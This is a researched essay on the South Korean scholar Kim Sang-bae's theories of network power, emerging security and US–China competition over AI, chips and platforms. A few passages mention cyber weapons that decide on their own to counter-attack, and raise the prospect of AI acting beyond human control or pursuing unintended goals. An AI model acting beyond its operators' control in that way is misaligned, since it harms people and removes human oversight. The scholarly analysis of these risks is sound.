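# Kim Sang-bae on technology, geopolitics and Korean AI governance

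## Kim Sang-bae's career and his network theory of power

Kim Sang-bae (김상배, Sangbae Kim in his English publications) is a South Korean scholar of international relations and a professor at Seoul National University. For more than twenty years he has studied how digital technology changes power between states, starting with the personal computer and then the internet, cyber security and artificial intelligence. His central idea is network power (네트워크 권력), which an actor has because of its position in a web of relations or because it sets the rules of that web, and not only because of the money, factories or weapons it owns. He uses it to interpret the digital rivalry between the United States and China, and to work out what South Korea can do between them.

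Kim studied diplomacy at Seoul National University (BA 1989, MA 1991) and received his doctorate in political science from Indiana University in 2000. He was next at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research institute, according to the byline of *Explaining the Resurgence of U.S. Competitiveness* (Hart and Kim, 2002), an article he wrote with the Indiana political scientist Jeffrey Hart. He joined the Seoul National University faculty in 2003.

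The best record of Kim's later posts is his own. *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* ("Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony"; Kim, 2024), the slides of a talk to a software industry conference, lists his positions as of December 2024. He had directed the university's future warfare research centre since 2019, was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022, and had headed two learned societies since 2023, one for cyber security and one for information and world politics. The author's note to *사이버 안보의 진화* ("The Evolution of Cyber Security"; Kim, 2023) also lists him as head of the university's institute for international affairs, a post absent from the 2024 list. Both lists contain only academic posts and no government advisory roles.

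### Windows, Intel and Japan's computer makers

Kim's 2007 book, *Standards Competition in the Information Age*, deals with Wintelism (윈텔리즘) and the Japanese computer industry. Kim took the term, which combines "Windows" and "Intel", from Michael Borrus and John Zysman. They used it in 1997 for a form of competition in which firms fight over technical standards and the company that assembles the final product no longer controls the market. Kim had published the core of his own argument in English by 2002.

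Kim (2002), in *Hardware Institutions for Software Technologies*, pointed out a puzzle in Japan's computer industry. The government had used much the same tools to promote hardware and software: industry targeting, joint research projects, protection from imports and financial incentives. Even so, Japanese firms excelled in memory chips, flat panels and disk drives but had almost no presence in microprocessors or operating systems. NEC, the largest Japanese maker of personal computers, held 4.8 per cent of the world market in 1995.

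Intel and Microsoft, the firms that did control the market, hardly made computers. When IBM brought out its PC in 1981, it bought the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and other manufacturers soon copied the machine. Kim and Hart traced what happened next in a chapter for *Information Technologies and Global Politics* (2002), edited by Rosenau and Singh. Every copy needed an Intel-type chip and Microsoft's system, so the price war between IBM and its imitators enlarged the market for both suppliers. Developers wrote software for the machines with the most users, and that software attracted more buyers. Faster Intel chips gave people a reason to want new versions of Windows, which in turn gave them a reason to replace their old computers. By the late 1990s Microsoft's systems ran on about 90 per cent of the world's personal computers. Apple's Macintosh never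 caught up, although some experts thought it was technically better.

Intel and Microsoft kept this position with a policy that Borrus and Zysman called "open but owned". They let other firms build on their standards, because wide use made the standards valuable, and sued firms that copied the protected parts. Openness and protection conflicted, since strict protection slows the spread of a standard. The two companies also had to keep improving their products so that rivals would not overtake them between generations. Hart and Kim defined the outcome as the dominance of component suppliers over assemblers. IBM, the largest assembler, lost about $4.9 billion in 1992.

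Kim explains why American firms could do this and Japanese firms could not through what he calls technological fitness. He borrows two measures from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt: coupling, or how closely the steps of production must follow each other in place and time, and causal complexity, or how far the steps feed back into one another. Memory chips are fairly tightly coupled and fairly low in complexity. A plant costs a great deal, but engineers can foresee the next generation and approach it by small improvements. That suited Japan's large industrial groups, the keiretsu, which could pay for plants through bad years, and the trade ministry, MITI, which could pick a target and trust that it would still matter several years later.

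Software and chip design are loosely coupled and complex, and nobody can forecast their development well enough to plan it. MITI's three big computing projects of the 1980s ran for five to nine years, during which the market moved to the personal computer. American policy worked differently, and Hart and Kim give much of the credit to antitrust law. Under pressure from the Justice Department, IBM decided in 1969 to sell its software separately from its machines, which opened a market for independent suppliers.

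NEC's decline is Kim's most telling case, though it also raises some doubt about his explanation. For years NEC sold the PC-98 in Japan, a computer of its own design that was incompatible with other companies' machines. Foreign computers handled Japanese characters badly, which kept competitors out. In the early 1990s IBM Japan solved the problem in software, and Compaq entered the market with cheap IBM-compatible machines. NEC's share of the Japanese market fell from 52 per cent in 1992 to 29.9 per cent in 1997, the year it gave up its own standard.

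A separate study, *Innovation and Control in Standards Architectures*, reports that the PC-98 standard's share fell from 60 to 33 per cent in five years and offers a simpler explanation. Windows provided a common layer across all Intel-based Japanese computers, so NEC's large library of older software was no longer an advantage. This supports Kim's view that control of the standard decided the outcome. It gives less support to his account of institutions, because the keiretsu and MITI were also in place during the more than ten years in which NEC ran a locked-in standard successfully, at least in Japan.

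### From structural power to network power

Kim and Hart accept that the economic concepts of network externalities (a product gains value as more people use it), lock-in and first-mover advantage can explain why Intel and Microsoft won. But they think these concepts leave out the effect on power between countries. So they distinguish material power, the capabilities with which one actor controls another, from structural power, the ability to change the rules under which everyone acts. The second term comes from the political economist Susan Strange. She had said nothing about technical standards, but Kim and Hart argue that control over them is clearly a form of structural power.

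The argument extends from firms to states through intellectual property. Intel and Microsoft lobbied Washington for stronger intellectual property laws and for pressure on foreign governments to enforce them. The US government made China's normal trade status, and US support for its entry to the World Trade Organization, conditional on stricter enforcement of rules that protected the position of American companies.

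In the 2010 book *Information Revolution and Power Transformation*, Kim extended this from the computer industry to politics in general, describing a shift from resource power to network power. Network power is broader than structural power, which meant setting rules. It also includes position, since an actor may gain influence simply because other actors' connections run through it. Kim did not coin the phrase, which Shepard (2017), in *Network Power*, traces to a 2003 article by David Singh Grewal. Grewal argued that dominance under globalisation comes less from command than from convergence on common standards. This argument is very close to the Windows case, which Kim and Hart had published a year earlier.

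Resources still mattered in Kim's early work. In the 2002 chapter, the winner needs a base in manufacturing and innovation as well as control over the rules.

### Arachne against the realists

The 2014 book *Arachne's International Politics*, subtitled "the challenge of the network theory of world politics", turns network power into a theory of world politics. In Greek myth, Arachne is a weaver who challenges the goddess Athena to a contest and is turned into a spider. The myth suits the book because Kim pictures the world as a web and challenges realism, the established school that explains world politics by the competition of states for power and security.

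He had prepared the challenge in a 2008 article directed at three realist assumptions: that the state is a single, self-contained actor, that its power is measured by what it possesses, and that states exist in anarchy, with no government above them. Kim answers each with a network concept. He replaces the self-contained state with the network state (네트워크 국가), which acts through and together with firms, other states and non-state groups. He replaces the count of possessions with network power, and separate units under anarchy with overlapping networks.

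Kim even changes a standard Korean term to fit this idea. Koreans usually call the United States, China, Japan and Russia the four surrounding "powers", but the title of one of his articles on cyber security, *사이버 안보의 주변4망(網)과 한국* ("Four Neighbouring Network-States and South Korea"), replaces the character for "strong" with the one for "net". *지식네트워크의 세계정치* (2008) ("The Global Politics of Knowledge Networks"), published by the Seoul institute for international affairs, counts knowledge networks as actors in world politics, alongside nation states and multinational companies.

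Kim draws on three bodies of theory. Social network theory maps the ties between actors and examines what an actor gains from its position among them, for instance by bridging a structural hole, a gap between two groups that have no other link. Network organisation theory treats the network as a way of organising people that is looser than a hierarchy and more lasting than a market exchange. Actor-network theory, which comes from the sociology of science, studies how an actor wins others over to its own definition of a problem, a process called translation. It also counts objects as actors. Kim's 2023 essay applies this idea to computer viruses and malicious code, which it calls "non-human actors" with their own capacity to act.

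Combining network theories lets Kim cover a wide range of subjects but makes his work somewhat less consistent. Social network theory takes actors as given and measures the ties between them, while actor-network theory holds that the ties make the actors what they are. The same explanation cannot easily treat a state in both ways, and readers often have to work out which one Kim means.

### The five shifts of 2024

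By December 2024 Kim had widened the scheme to five shifts, which he arranged around the spread of AI. His slides list them in single lines:

| What changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Power | resource power | network power |
| Security | traditional security | emerging security |
| The state | nation state | network state |
| Hegemony | the American era | a new era? |
| Order | international order | post-international order |

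Kim uses the term emerging security (신흥안보) for the process by which small, everyday risks grow into matters of national security. The question mark in the hegemony row is his. The list doesn't specify what AI does in each case, but much of this appears in other parts of the talk and in the 2023 essay.

Kim traces power from Wintelism to "Googlearchy", the rule of Google's search algorithm and the other large American platforms, then to the alliance of phone makers around Android, and finally to AI. He asks whether Nvidia's graphics processors now hold the position Intel once held. The 2023 essay also describes cyber attacks that select their own course, defences that use AI to detect them, and a possible future in which the two fight with no human involved. It argues that governments need big technology companies, hackers and ordinary citizens to fight or defend themselves in information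 warfare, because these groups were once its targets but now wage it.

Kim bases his treatment of hegemony on the idea that each contest for world leadership has a leading industry. Britain and the United States competed in electrical engineering and cars, the United States and the Soviet Union in space, aviation and nuclear technology, and the United States and Japan in electronics and computers. AI may be this century's leading industry, but Kim does not predict that China will win the contest over it. He discusses international order only by contrasting the present system, based on nuclear weapons, with a possible one based on AI.

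These last two shifts are more research questions than findings. *디지털 국가책략의 개념화* ("Conceptualising Digital Statecraft"), an article on the website of Seoul National University's political science department, similarly says that hardly any theoretical work in the whole field starts from a combined change in power, state and order.

### Explanation or new description

A sceptic can object that network power is just another name for success. If the evidence that Microsoft had network power is that everybody used Windows, then network power cannot also explain why everybody used Windows. Kim and Hart's chapter strengthens this objection because they concede that the explanation of Wintel's victory lies largely in economics, and use structural power to describe what the victory meant.

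Kim's best reply is his work on Japan. He first classifies a technology by its coupling and complexity, then derives which institutions should do well with it. He compares two industries in one country under similar policies, so national culture or general economic decline cannot easily account for the difference between them. This is a real explanation that the facts could have contradicted. But it uses technological fitness to explain control of the standard.

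A state's position in a network can itself explain an outcome if the analyst describes the network before looking at the result. Another Korean scholar, Kim Hyung Min (2009), in *Introducing the New Concept of National Power*, defines "structural network power" as power arising from a state's location in networks of international relations. An observer can establish that location without knowing who later prevailed. Kim Sang-bae comes closest to this approach in the 2024 slides, when he discusses American sanctions. He argues that the United States is both at the centre of the network and ahead in quality. It gains when others learn inside its open ecosystem, and it can hold a rival back by shutting it out, but exclusion also drives the rival to build its own ecosystem. Events can support or refute these causal claims.

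AI raises a harder problem for the shift from resource power to network power. In 2002 Kim held that software needs less capital than hardware and rewards small, decentralised teams. In 2024 he called AI a "game of scale" and noted South Korea's plan to multiply its stock of the latest graphics processors fifteenfold. AI combines the costs of chip-making with the unpredictability of software, so it fits neither of his two original types. Owning resources also seems to matter more now than it did when Windows was the model, and his 2024 heading does not reflect that.

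### What Kim calls his approach

Kim calls his approach complex geopolitics (복합지정학), which joins classical geopolitics to the study of networks, technology and security discourse. Some readers may know this body of work as "techno-geopolitics" (기술지정학). Kim's term appears in the subtitles of his 2022 book on US–China digital competition and the 2023 essay, whose English version is Kim (2023), *The Evolution of Cyber Security*. In the 2024 slides, he comes close to the other label when he writes that technological competition plus geopolitical competition equals a contest for technological and security hegemony. But he immediately adds that the subject calls for complex geopolitics rather than the geopolitics of the past.

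"Techno-geopolitics" is therefore an outsider's slightly misleading shorthand, because it suggests that technology is all Kim adds to classical geopolitics. "Platform geopolitics" and "AI geopolitics" are narrower terms for particular arenas of the rivalry. In the 2023 essay, Kim explains that he uses the broader term because cyber security needs classical geopolitical analysis but is too complex for that analysis alone.

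## How a technical risk becomes a security problem

Classical geopolitics explains what states do by their location, territory and military strength. Kim keeps this analysis because Northeast Asia still faces the threats it was designed to explain, including North Korea's nuclear weapons. But as he remarked in a keynote speech in Tokyo in April 2023, South Koreans have lived with the danger of war for so long that many hardly feel it. Everyday threats such as an epidemic can frighten them more. Complex geopolitics covers both kinds of threat. It studies armies and territory, along with the networks through which harm spreads and the public discussion that leads people to treat something as a threat. Kim believes great-power rivalry aggravates everyday risks more in Northeast Asia than in any other region, though he offers no comparison to support this.

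Lee Seung-wook's *In the Age of Polycrisis, Trends and Perspectives in Geopolitical Studies in South Korea* (2024) found that the classical approach still dominates South Korean geopolitical studies, and argued for research that goes beyond state-centred strategy. Kim partly does this by bringing in hackers, companies and viruses, but he usually asks how the South Korean state should respond to them.

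### From everyday incident to conflict between states

Kim takes the "emerging" in emerging security from complexity theory, where emergence is the appearance of large-scale order from many small interactions that nobody directs, as when ants build a hill. He prefers the term to the older "non-traditional security", which groups together everything that isn't military and implies that it matters less. A cannon and a virus can both kill, he told the Tokyo audience. His seven fields of emerging security include disease, climate, nuclear power, supply chains and cyber attacks. Not all of these are new. Lim Eun-jung, an energy specialist who works with him on the concept, pointed out at the same forum that energy supply already mattered in both world wars. The group is interested in how a risk grows, whether or not it is new.

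A technical risk first grows as small incidents accumulate. Kim calls this step 양질전화, the change of quantity into quality, an idea from dialectical philosophy. Each incident alone is a matter of ordinary safety. When one family has influenza, they need a doctor, and nobody treats it as a national security issue. Once infections pass a critical point, the whole country has a different kind of problem. Kim doesn't name a separate way to slow each step, but his examples imply some. For this step, they would be measures that keep the number of incidents low, such as quarantine or prompt software repairs.

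Kim's example from computing fits less well. Hackers crashing one person's computer is a nuisance, but it becomes a national matter if that computer runs critical infrastructure. The difference is the importance of the machine, not the number of incidents. A risk can evidently cross the threshold through either more incidents or a more important target, and Kim treats the two as one.

The second step is issue linkage (이슈연계). A problem that is already large in its own field spreads into others, as when an epidemic halts production and ordinary goods run short. The combined problem becomes too complicated for the existing system to handle. Kim adds that such links also lower the threshold. When health, trade and computer networks depend on one another, a smaller shock can start a crisis. Backup suppliers and systems that can fail without bringing down others would weaken this effect. Kim himself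 puts more weight on resilience, the ability to return to normal after the damage, because no country has a defence ready for every threat.

In the third step, the linked crisis reaches governments, which blame each other for it or use it against each other. This leads to closed borders, sanctions and disputes within and between alliances. Agreements between governments could stop this, but the examples in Kim's slides for a November 2022 lecture had mixed results. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 to restrain cyber attacks, but the attacks continued. US–Russian talks in 2021 reportedly had some success against REvil, the Russian group that attacked the software company Kaseya that July and demanded $70 million.

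By 2023 Kim had added that the process can also run in the opposite direction, starting at the top, when a war or a contest between great powers activates dormant risks. This version is more realistic and matches what happened to supply chains. It is also harder to refute, because a crisis that skips the early steps no longer counts against the model.

### The Sony Pictures hack

In 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, the studio behind *The Interview*, a film about assassinating North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. Kim Sang-bae uses the case to show how an attack on a private company can become an international political event. He does not divide the case into his three steps, but it is a good one to try them on.

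Quantity is hard to show in the Sony case because the hack was a single incident. The accumulation has to come from earlier attacks that South Korean authorities attributed to North Korea. In July 2009, about 270,000 hijacked computers flooded 23 websites with traffic, including those of the South Korean president's office and the US Treasury. In March 2013, an attack paralysed South Korean broadcasters and banks. American officials could therefore see the Sony hack as part of a series.

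Linkage is easier to find, because the hackers wanted to stop the film from being shown, which tied computer security to free expression and to the standing of a foreign head of state. The third step took only days. On 19 December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for the hack, and on 21 December Obama called it "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportional response. From 19 December North Korean websites were hard to reach, and the country's 3G network also failed. Kim titles this part "US–North Korean cyber war?" and does not say who caused the failures. In January and April 2015 Obama ordered economic sanctions whose targets included North Korea's military intelligence agency.

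Securitization is the process by which influential actors turn an issue into a security threat by describing it as one. The 2014 Sony hack is an odd example because the president played it down. Obama called it "vandalism," a word for petty crime, and seems to have chosen the word to keep the matter below the level of war, but the United States still imposed sanctions. The FBI's decision to name North Korea probably did more to escalate the case than Obama's label did to calm it.

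Kello's *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* also uses Sony as a case, alongside the cyber attacks on Estonia and Iran. Like Kim, Kello argues that cyberspace disrupts relations between states and lets non-state actors provoke crises.

### The virtual spear and the net shield

The title of Kim's 2018 book on cyber security, *Virtual Spear and Net Shield*, alludes to an old Chinese story about a merchant who boasts that his spear can pierce any shield and that his shield can stop any spear. The Korean word for contradiction, 모순, combines the characters for "spear" and "shield". In Kim's version the spears have the advantage, because they are invisible and very numerous and the shield is a net full of holes.

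Kim explains the image with four features of cyber security. The internet is a network with countless gaps, so attackers generally have the advantage, though an attack can spread back to whoever launched it. He counts the software itself as an actor. Private hackers carry out many attacks, but states increasingly back them or take the lead themselves, as Russia did against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

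The fourth feature is that discourse partly creates the threat. Much of the danger lies in the future or out of sight, so people must be persuaded that it exists. Even after an attack, investigators often cannot prove who did it, and the most convincing account of the culprit carries great weight. For the attacks Kim lists as North Korean, for example, South Korean agencies based their conclusions largely on internet addresses and similarities with earlier attacks, evidence that a careful attacker can fake.

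Of the four, the attacker's advantage is the most doubtful. Kim notes in his slides that the attacks on Ukrainian websites just before Russia's invasion in February 2022 did not seem to cause great damage, and that Ukraine held its own in the information war that followed. Western technology companies helped it. A network that many people are repairing may be more resilient than the image of a net suggests.

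### Machines that attack, weapons that fail

Kim wrote in his December 2024 slides that the US–China contest over AI is itself "emerging" through the three steps, but he listed the steps in a single line without developing them. His colleague Yoon Jeong-hyun applies each step to AI in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics*, a collection that opens with a chapter by Kim. Kim's writing is more useful on particular dangers.

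His scenario of automated attack and defence goes further than two programs fighting each other without people. In the 2022 slides he expected cyber weapons to soon diagnose and repair their own weak points, after which they might decide for themselves to strike back at an attacker as a form of pre-emptive defence. He also asked what would happen if an AI developed a virus. Lee Jong-jin, who wrote the joint volume's chapter on cyber security, is more cautious and concludes by stressing AI's "limited agency". According to the same volume, attackers already use AI models to exploit weaknesses in their targets, but long campaigns without human intervention are still to come. So the battle between machines that Kim imagined in 2023 had not yet happened when the book appeared.

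Kim worries about autonomous weapons failing at least as much as about them succeeding. An enemy could hack a weapon that selects its own targets and turn it against its owner, or interfere at any point as the weapon observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Weapons can also fail without an enemy's interference. The amount of source code in them is growing fast, and Kim borrows the term "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen in systems this complex.

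People are also a weak point, because a manipulated screen or a deepfake can lead an operator to make the decision an enemy wants. Cognitive warfare extends this manipulation to whole populations. Kim describes it as starting from the receivers and looking for vulnerable points in how they think, whereas older propaganda concentrated on sending out a message. He also mentions that others have raised the future possibility of manipulating the brain directly through computer interfaces.

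The connection with nuclear weapons is the most serious of these dangers. Cold War nuclear systems were largely analogue, but today's are networked, so a hacker could do more harm. Kim's Korean example is "left of launch", an American programme to disable missiles before or just after firing, which he says began after North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013. North Korean launches then failed unusually often. He cites a report in the London *Times* that attributed some of the failures to technical defects and others to American computer viruses. Nobody outside the two governments can tell which were which. That uncertainty is dangerous because a state that doubts its missiles will work may be tempted to fire them early.

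Kim then discusses a possible change from an international order based on nuclear weapons to one based on AI, but he has not yet explained how the new order would work. The nuclear order depended on the fear of retaliation and on a small number of states with weapons that others could roughly count. AI models are software that companies develop and that anyone can copy once they are public. Deterrence would therefore have to work differently in an order based on AI.

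### Killer robots, summits and a missing danger

Kim argues that governments both cooperate and compete over rules for military AI. They share a fear of "killer robots", but each also promotes the rules that suit its interests. He points to a 2024 United Nations resolution on AI and to REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The summits run alongside the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons and an American-led political declaration, according to an article that HCSS, a Dutch strategic studies centre, published around the time of the Seoul summit in September 2024. An independent REAIM commission was to recommend a framework for governing military AI by the end of 2025. Kim mentions these efforts briefly and does not propose a specific limit, for instance on which decisions a machine may take.

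In the 2023 essay, the Tokyo keynote and the slides of 2022 and 2024, Kim does not discuss the danger of an AI acting on its own beyond human control. Nor does he discuss misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The 2024 slides list "post-human technology security" among the issues AI raises, but do not explain the phrase. Another Korean author, Shim Sang-min (2023), did raise the danger of losing control in *인공지능(AI)의 군사적 이용 문제에서 한국의 리더십을 기대한다* ("Expecting South Korean Leadership on the Military Use of AI"). He asked who is responsible if an AI mistakes a civilian for a soldier, at what stage human control must begin, and how humanity could prevent an AI from acting on its own beyond human control, giving Skynet from the *Terminator* films as an example. In the joint volume, Song Tae-eun, rather than Kim, writes on AI risk management and AI safety.

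The omission follows from how Kim sees the problem. He calls software an actor, but in his examples the harm comes from an enemy who uses a machine, a hacker who takes it over, or a fault. His closest example to a loss of control is the weapon that decides to counter-attack, and even that weapon serves the side that built it.

### Can the model tell which risks will escalate?

Kim describes the new threats as "X-events", extreme events outside the 95 or 99 per cent of cases for which planners prepare, and gives the Fukushima nuclear accident as the standard example. He adds that cause and effect are hard to separate in complex systems. The critical points in his diagram have no values, so an analyst can tell that a risk has crossed one only when the crisis has arrived.

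A second hack from December 2014 shows the drawback of this. Hackers sent malicious files to employees of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, stole confidential documents and released some of them in four batches. They threatened to destroy the plants unless the reactors were shut down by 25 December, but the date passed without incident. By the model's logic, this attack should have been the more explosive one, because it linked computer security to nuclear safety and public fear. Yet the United States imposed sanctions over the film studio hack, while Kim reports no comparable retaliation in the nuclear case and treats it mainly as psychological warfare. Whether Washington chose to respond seems to have mattered more than the number of links.

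*The Politics and Governance of Non-Traditional Security*, published in *International Studies Quarterly*, makes a broader version of this criticism. It argues that research on securitization does little to explain why issues become security matters, and that similar securitization has led to different outcomes in different times and places. Kim's first two steps supply some of the missing explanation because they describe material changes and not only speech. They are most useful for deciding where to look, since a government can map which systems depend on each other before anything goes wrong.

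At the Tokyo forum Lee Won-deok, a specialist on Japan, asked Kim why all these risks had to be called security problems. Kim replied that the question should be how, and under what conditions, something becomes a security problem, and that the new threats need different responses from the old ones. His reply gives a good reason to study the process but does not quite answer Lee, because a researcher can study how disease or hacking becomes a security issue while advising governments not to treat it as one.

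The advice matters because labelling a risk a security problem has consequences. Ko and Jung, in *Cyber Securitization and Comprehensive Response of Cyber Threats*, accept that North Korea makes a security approach to hacking unavoidable in South Korea, but warn that too much of it can weaken the security of individuals and society. Yoon (2024), in *인공지능과 국가안보* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security"), describes AI as both something to protect and something that can be used to threaten. This dual role creates the conditions for a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look to another like preparations for attack.

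Kim warns of "hyper-securitization", and he told the forum that conflict in a soft field such as digital technology can create a military confrontation that did not exist before. If that is right, calling AI a security issue can help cause the rivalry it describes. But he doesn't apply the warning to his own advice that South Korea should see AI through the concept of emerging security, or to his claim that AI weapons may decide future wars. The rivalry has other causes, and no one has measured how much the language adds to it. Still, a theory that counts speech among the causes of conflict should include guidance on when its users should avoid calling something a security issue.

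## The US–China contest over AI, chips and platforms

Kim's main work on this rivalry is his 2022 book, *US–China Digital Hegemony Competition*, which describes a contest in three dimensions: technology, standards and appeal (매력). Technology concerns who makes the better chip, network or program, and standards concern whose designs and rules everyone else builds on. Appeal is the power to attract people, whether to an app or to a political system's values. In his 2024 slides, Kim connects standards and appeal with the pandemic, when meetings, shopping and entertainment moved online and companies competed for the users of whole platforms.

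Kim set out an earlier version of the scheme in a 2012 article in the journal *Asia Review*, which describes competition over technical standards, over policies and institutions, and over ideas. His best example is China's attempt to do without Windows.

In the late 1990s the Chinese government began paying for work on Linux, a free operating system, partly because it disliked depending on Microsoft. Microsoft responded with concessions. In 2003 it opened the Windows source code to 60 countries, including China. It tolerated piracy and later sold Windows and Office in China for between $7 and $10, less than street sellers paid for the blank discs, while customers in the United States and Europe paid several hundred dollars. By 2007 Windows had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market, although China supplied only 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's worldwide revenue. Kim argues that Microsoft won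 despite these concessions, because China gave up its own standard.

American companies supplied the technical standard but did worse on institutions, because Beijing decided how people could use it. Microsoft, Yahoo and Cisco had to accept Chinese censorship rules to enter the market, as did Google in 2006. After hackers broke into the email accounts of human rights activists, Google announced in January 2010 that it might leave China. It sent Chinese users to its Hong Kong site for a few months, then stopped in June, when its licence was about to expire.

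### AI in three dimensions

Kim at first treated AI as one part of the digital contest. His chapter on platform competition, written during the pandemic, divides the contest into four layers: 5G networks and phones, AI and cloud data, media, and online shopping and payments. By December 2024 he expected AI to lead the whole contest and distinguished three dimensions of AI competition. His opening chapter in the 2025 volume on AI and international politics has a section on each dimension.

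The first, technology and platforms, includes national plans (China's of 2017 and America's of 2019), chips, models and the ecosystems in which programmers work. Kim notes that about 10 per cent of the users of GitHub, an American code-sharing site, were Chinese in 2021. Many Chinese developers therefore depended on a service that the US government might close to them.

The second dimension is regulation and discourse. Each government restricts the other's products and justifies the restrictions. In October 2019 the United States blacklisted eight Chinese companies, including the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China restricts ChatGPT. Kim adds that the United States, China and the European Union mean different things by AI security, which can refer to the security of the public, the economy, a regime, the military or the individual.

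The third dimension, diplomacy and arms, covers alliances, export controls and AI weapons. The Global Partnership on AI was founded in June 2020, and Kim says the United States joined it late, to check China. The United States also raises AI in the G7 and in its smaller security groupings. China prefers the United Nations and the BRICS group, and it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

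These headings differ from those of the 2022 book. Standards now come under technology, arms is a new heading, and appeal no longer has its own, although parts of it remain under platforms and discourse. The change makes room for export controls, which have mattered a great deal, but makes it harder to discuss why a company in a third country might choose a Chinese or American model without being pressed to.

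In the 2025 chapter, Kim calls AI a "general-purpose technology" and describes a growing perception that whoever wins in AI will dominate international politics, but he does not say who will win.

### Openness, blockade and backlash

Kim sums up the technological balance in a four-character phrase, 양중질미, meaning that China has quantity and America has quality. China produces large numbers of scientific papers and patents and has caught up in applied technology, but it is weaker in the original inventions behind that technology. Kim asks whether China's quantity can turn into quality and whether the United States can prevent this, and he answers by describing three effects.

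The effect of openness is to keep the United States at the centre of the network, because foreigners who build inside American ecosystems make those ecosystems more valuable, as happened with Windows in China. The effect of blockade is to slow a rival down, while the "reverse effect of blockade" (봉쇄의 역효과) is to push that rival to build its own ecosystem.

Openness may no longer favour the United States. Kim's own slides group Meta with China's Alibaba as companies with open AI models, and OpenAI with Google as companies with closed ones. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese. If programmers in other countries build on those models, the effect Kim describes will help China.

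Semiconductors are the best test of the blockade and backlash arguments. In *Clashes of techno-statecraft* (2024), Moon and Yeon describe the American rules of 7 October 2022, which banned or limited the transfer to China of leading graphics processors, the equipment for making advanced chips, and the knowledge needed to produce them. Later evidence supports both arguments, but not strongly.

Kim's December 2024 slides list China's weak performance in AI chips, alongside Nvidia's lead and the American sanctions, as points in favour of the blockade. He does not say how much of this weakness the sanctions caused.

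In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a model developed at unusually low cost. In its description of the 2025 volume, the publisher stresses that this happened while the United States was tightening its export controls. The model's low cost shows that Chinese engineers can do more with limited computing power, but not that China can make the chips itself.

The backlash is also hard to separate from plans that China already had. Beijing supported Linux in the 1990s, long before the chip controls. In 2015 its "Made in China 2025" programme set a target of producing 70 per cent of core parts and materials at home by 2025. The sanctions probably added customers for domestic chips, since private companies had less reason to buy them while they could get Nvidia's. According to the same description, the American controls encouraged the internet companies ByteDance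 and Tencent to use AI chips from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company itself under American sanctions. Controls on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, also helped China's own ecosystem to grow, by the same account.

Lee Seung-ju, a political scientist at Chung-Ang University, describes a precedent in the satellite industry, where strict American export controls led satellite makers to avoid American suppliers, which then lost market share. Lee's account appears in a chapter of *美中竞争2050* ("US–China Competition 2050"), which Oh (2022) translated from Korean into Chinese.

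Kim's account of the blockade's two effects can explain any result, since he could say it worked if China falls behind or backfired if China catches up. He doesn't say how large either effect is or how long it lasts. The evidence so far suggests a testable version, in which sanctions reduce China's supply of chips for some years but the habit of using domestic chips lasts longer. If Chinese companies went back to Nvidia as soon as Washington allowed it, that would count heavily against a lasting backlash.

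### Companies and states as one platform

After more than a decade of explaining world politics through networks, Kim argued in a December 2023 article that the word "network" no longer described it well enough. A platform holds its members together more closely than a network does and is less open to outsiders.

Platform power begins with the same network effect that once favoured Windows. The company that owns a platform also sets the rules for how its users deal with one another. Because one company controls a platform used around the world, a keyword ban imposed from Silicon Valley or Shenzhen can affect speech in countries whose governments had no say in it.

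Kim thinks governments and platforms need each other, which economists who study regulation miss when they present the two as opponents, as they usually do. He relies on Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler's 2022 account of "state platform capitalism", in which governments use platform companies for national purposes. The companies cooperate because they want help abroad, and data and privileged markets at home. Kim calls this combination of government and platforms a platform state (플랫폼 국가).

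The American and Chinese versions differ in how the state deals with companies and where the money comes from. In the United States, loose regulation and incentives bring large platforms together with private venture capital and finance, and the government increasingly intervenes abroad on their behalf. China regulates its platforms strictly at home but supports their expansion abroad with state-backed finance and public–private partnerships.

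The term "platform state" suits China better than the United States. American companies' aims often differ from their government's, as the licences to supply Huawei show. Kim allows for variation between the two countries, but the term can suggest more agreement between Washington and Silicon Valley than there is.

Platform geopolitics (플랫폼 지정학) is the rivalry that arises as platform states try to draw other countries into their own infrastructure and rules. China does this through the Digital Silk Road, the part of its Belt and Road programme that finances digital infrastructure. The United States competes to supply the whole "stack" of infrastructure, hardware and software in third countries. This can happen gradually, as it did with payments. Kim's pandemic chapter describes how Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, invested in or joined with local payment companies in nine Asian markets,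 starting with India's Paytm in 2015. Together they reached 1.2 billion people, many of whom did not know they were joining a Chinese system.

### Data, TikTok and a divided internet

The two governments disagreed openly about data at the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019. The United States wanted data to move freely across borders, which suited American companies, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 55 per cent of the world cloud market that year. China regarded data as a national asset and invoked data sovereignty (데이터 주권), a state's right to control the data its people and companies produce. It required companies to store data inside the country and allowed foreign cloud companies to enter only with a Chinese partner, while Alibaba worked in the United States without such limits.

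By August 2020 Washington had moved closer to the Chinese position. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced a "clean cloud" policy, meant to keep Americans' personal data and companies' research away from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese providers. China, which was then drafting a data security law, added a clause allowing it to retaliate. Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, calls the result a digital security dilemma. The term fits because each side described its own restrictions as protection.

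The dispute reached ordinary users through TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020, the Trump administration ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business. China then added recommendation algorithms, the most valuable part of the app, to its list of controlled exports, which made a sale much harder. The Biden administration eased the pressure, but Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the app. TikTok is also Kim's best example of Chinese appeal, because young people around the world liked it. The United States responded with legal measures, as China had done earlier with American social networks.

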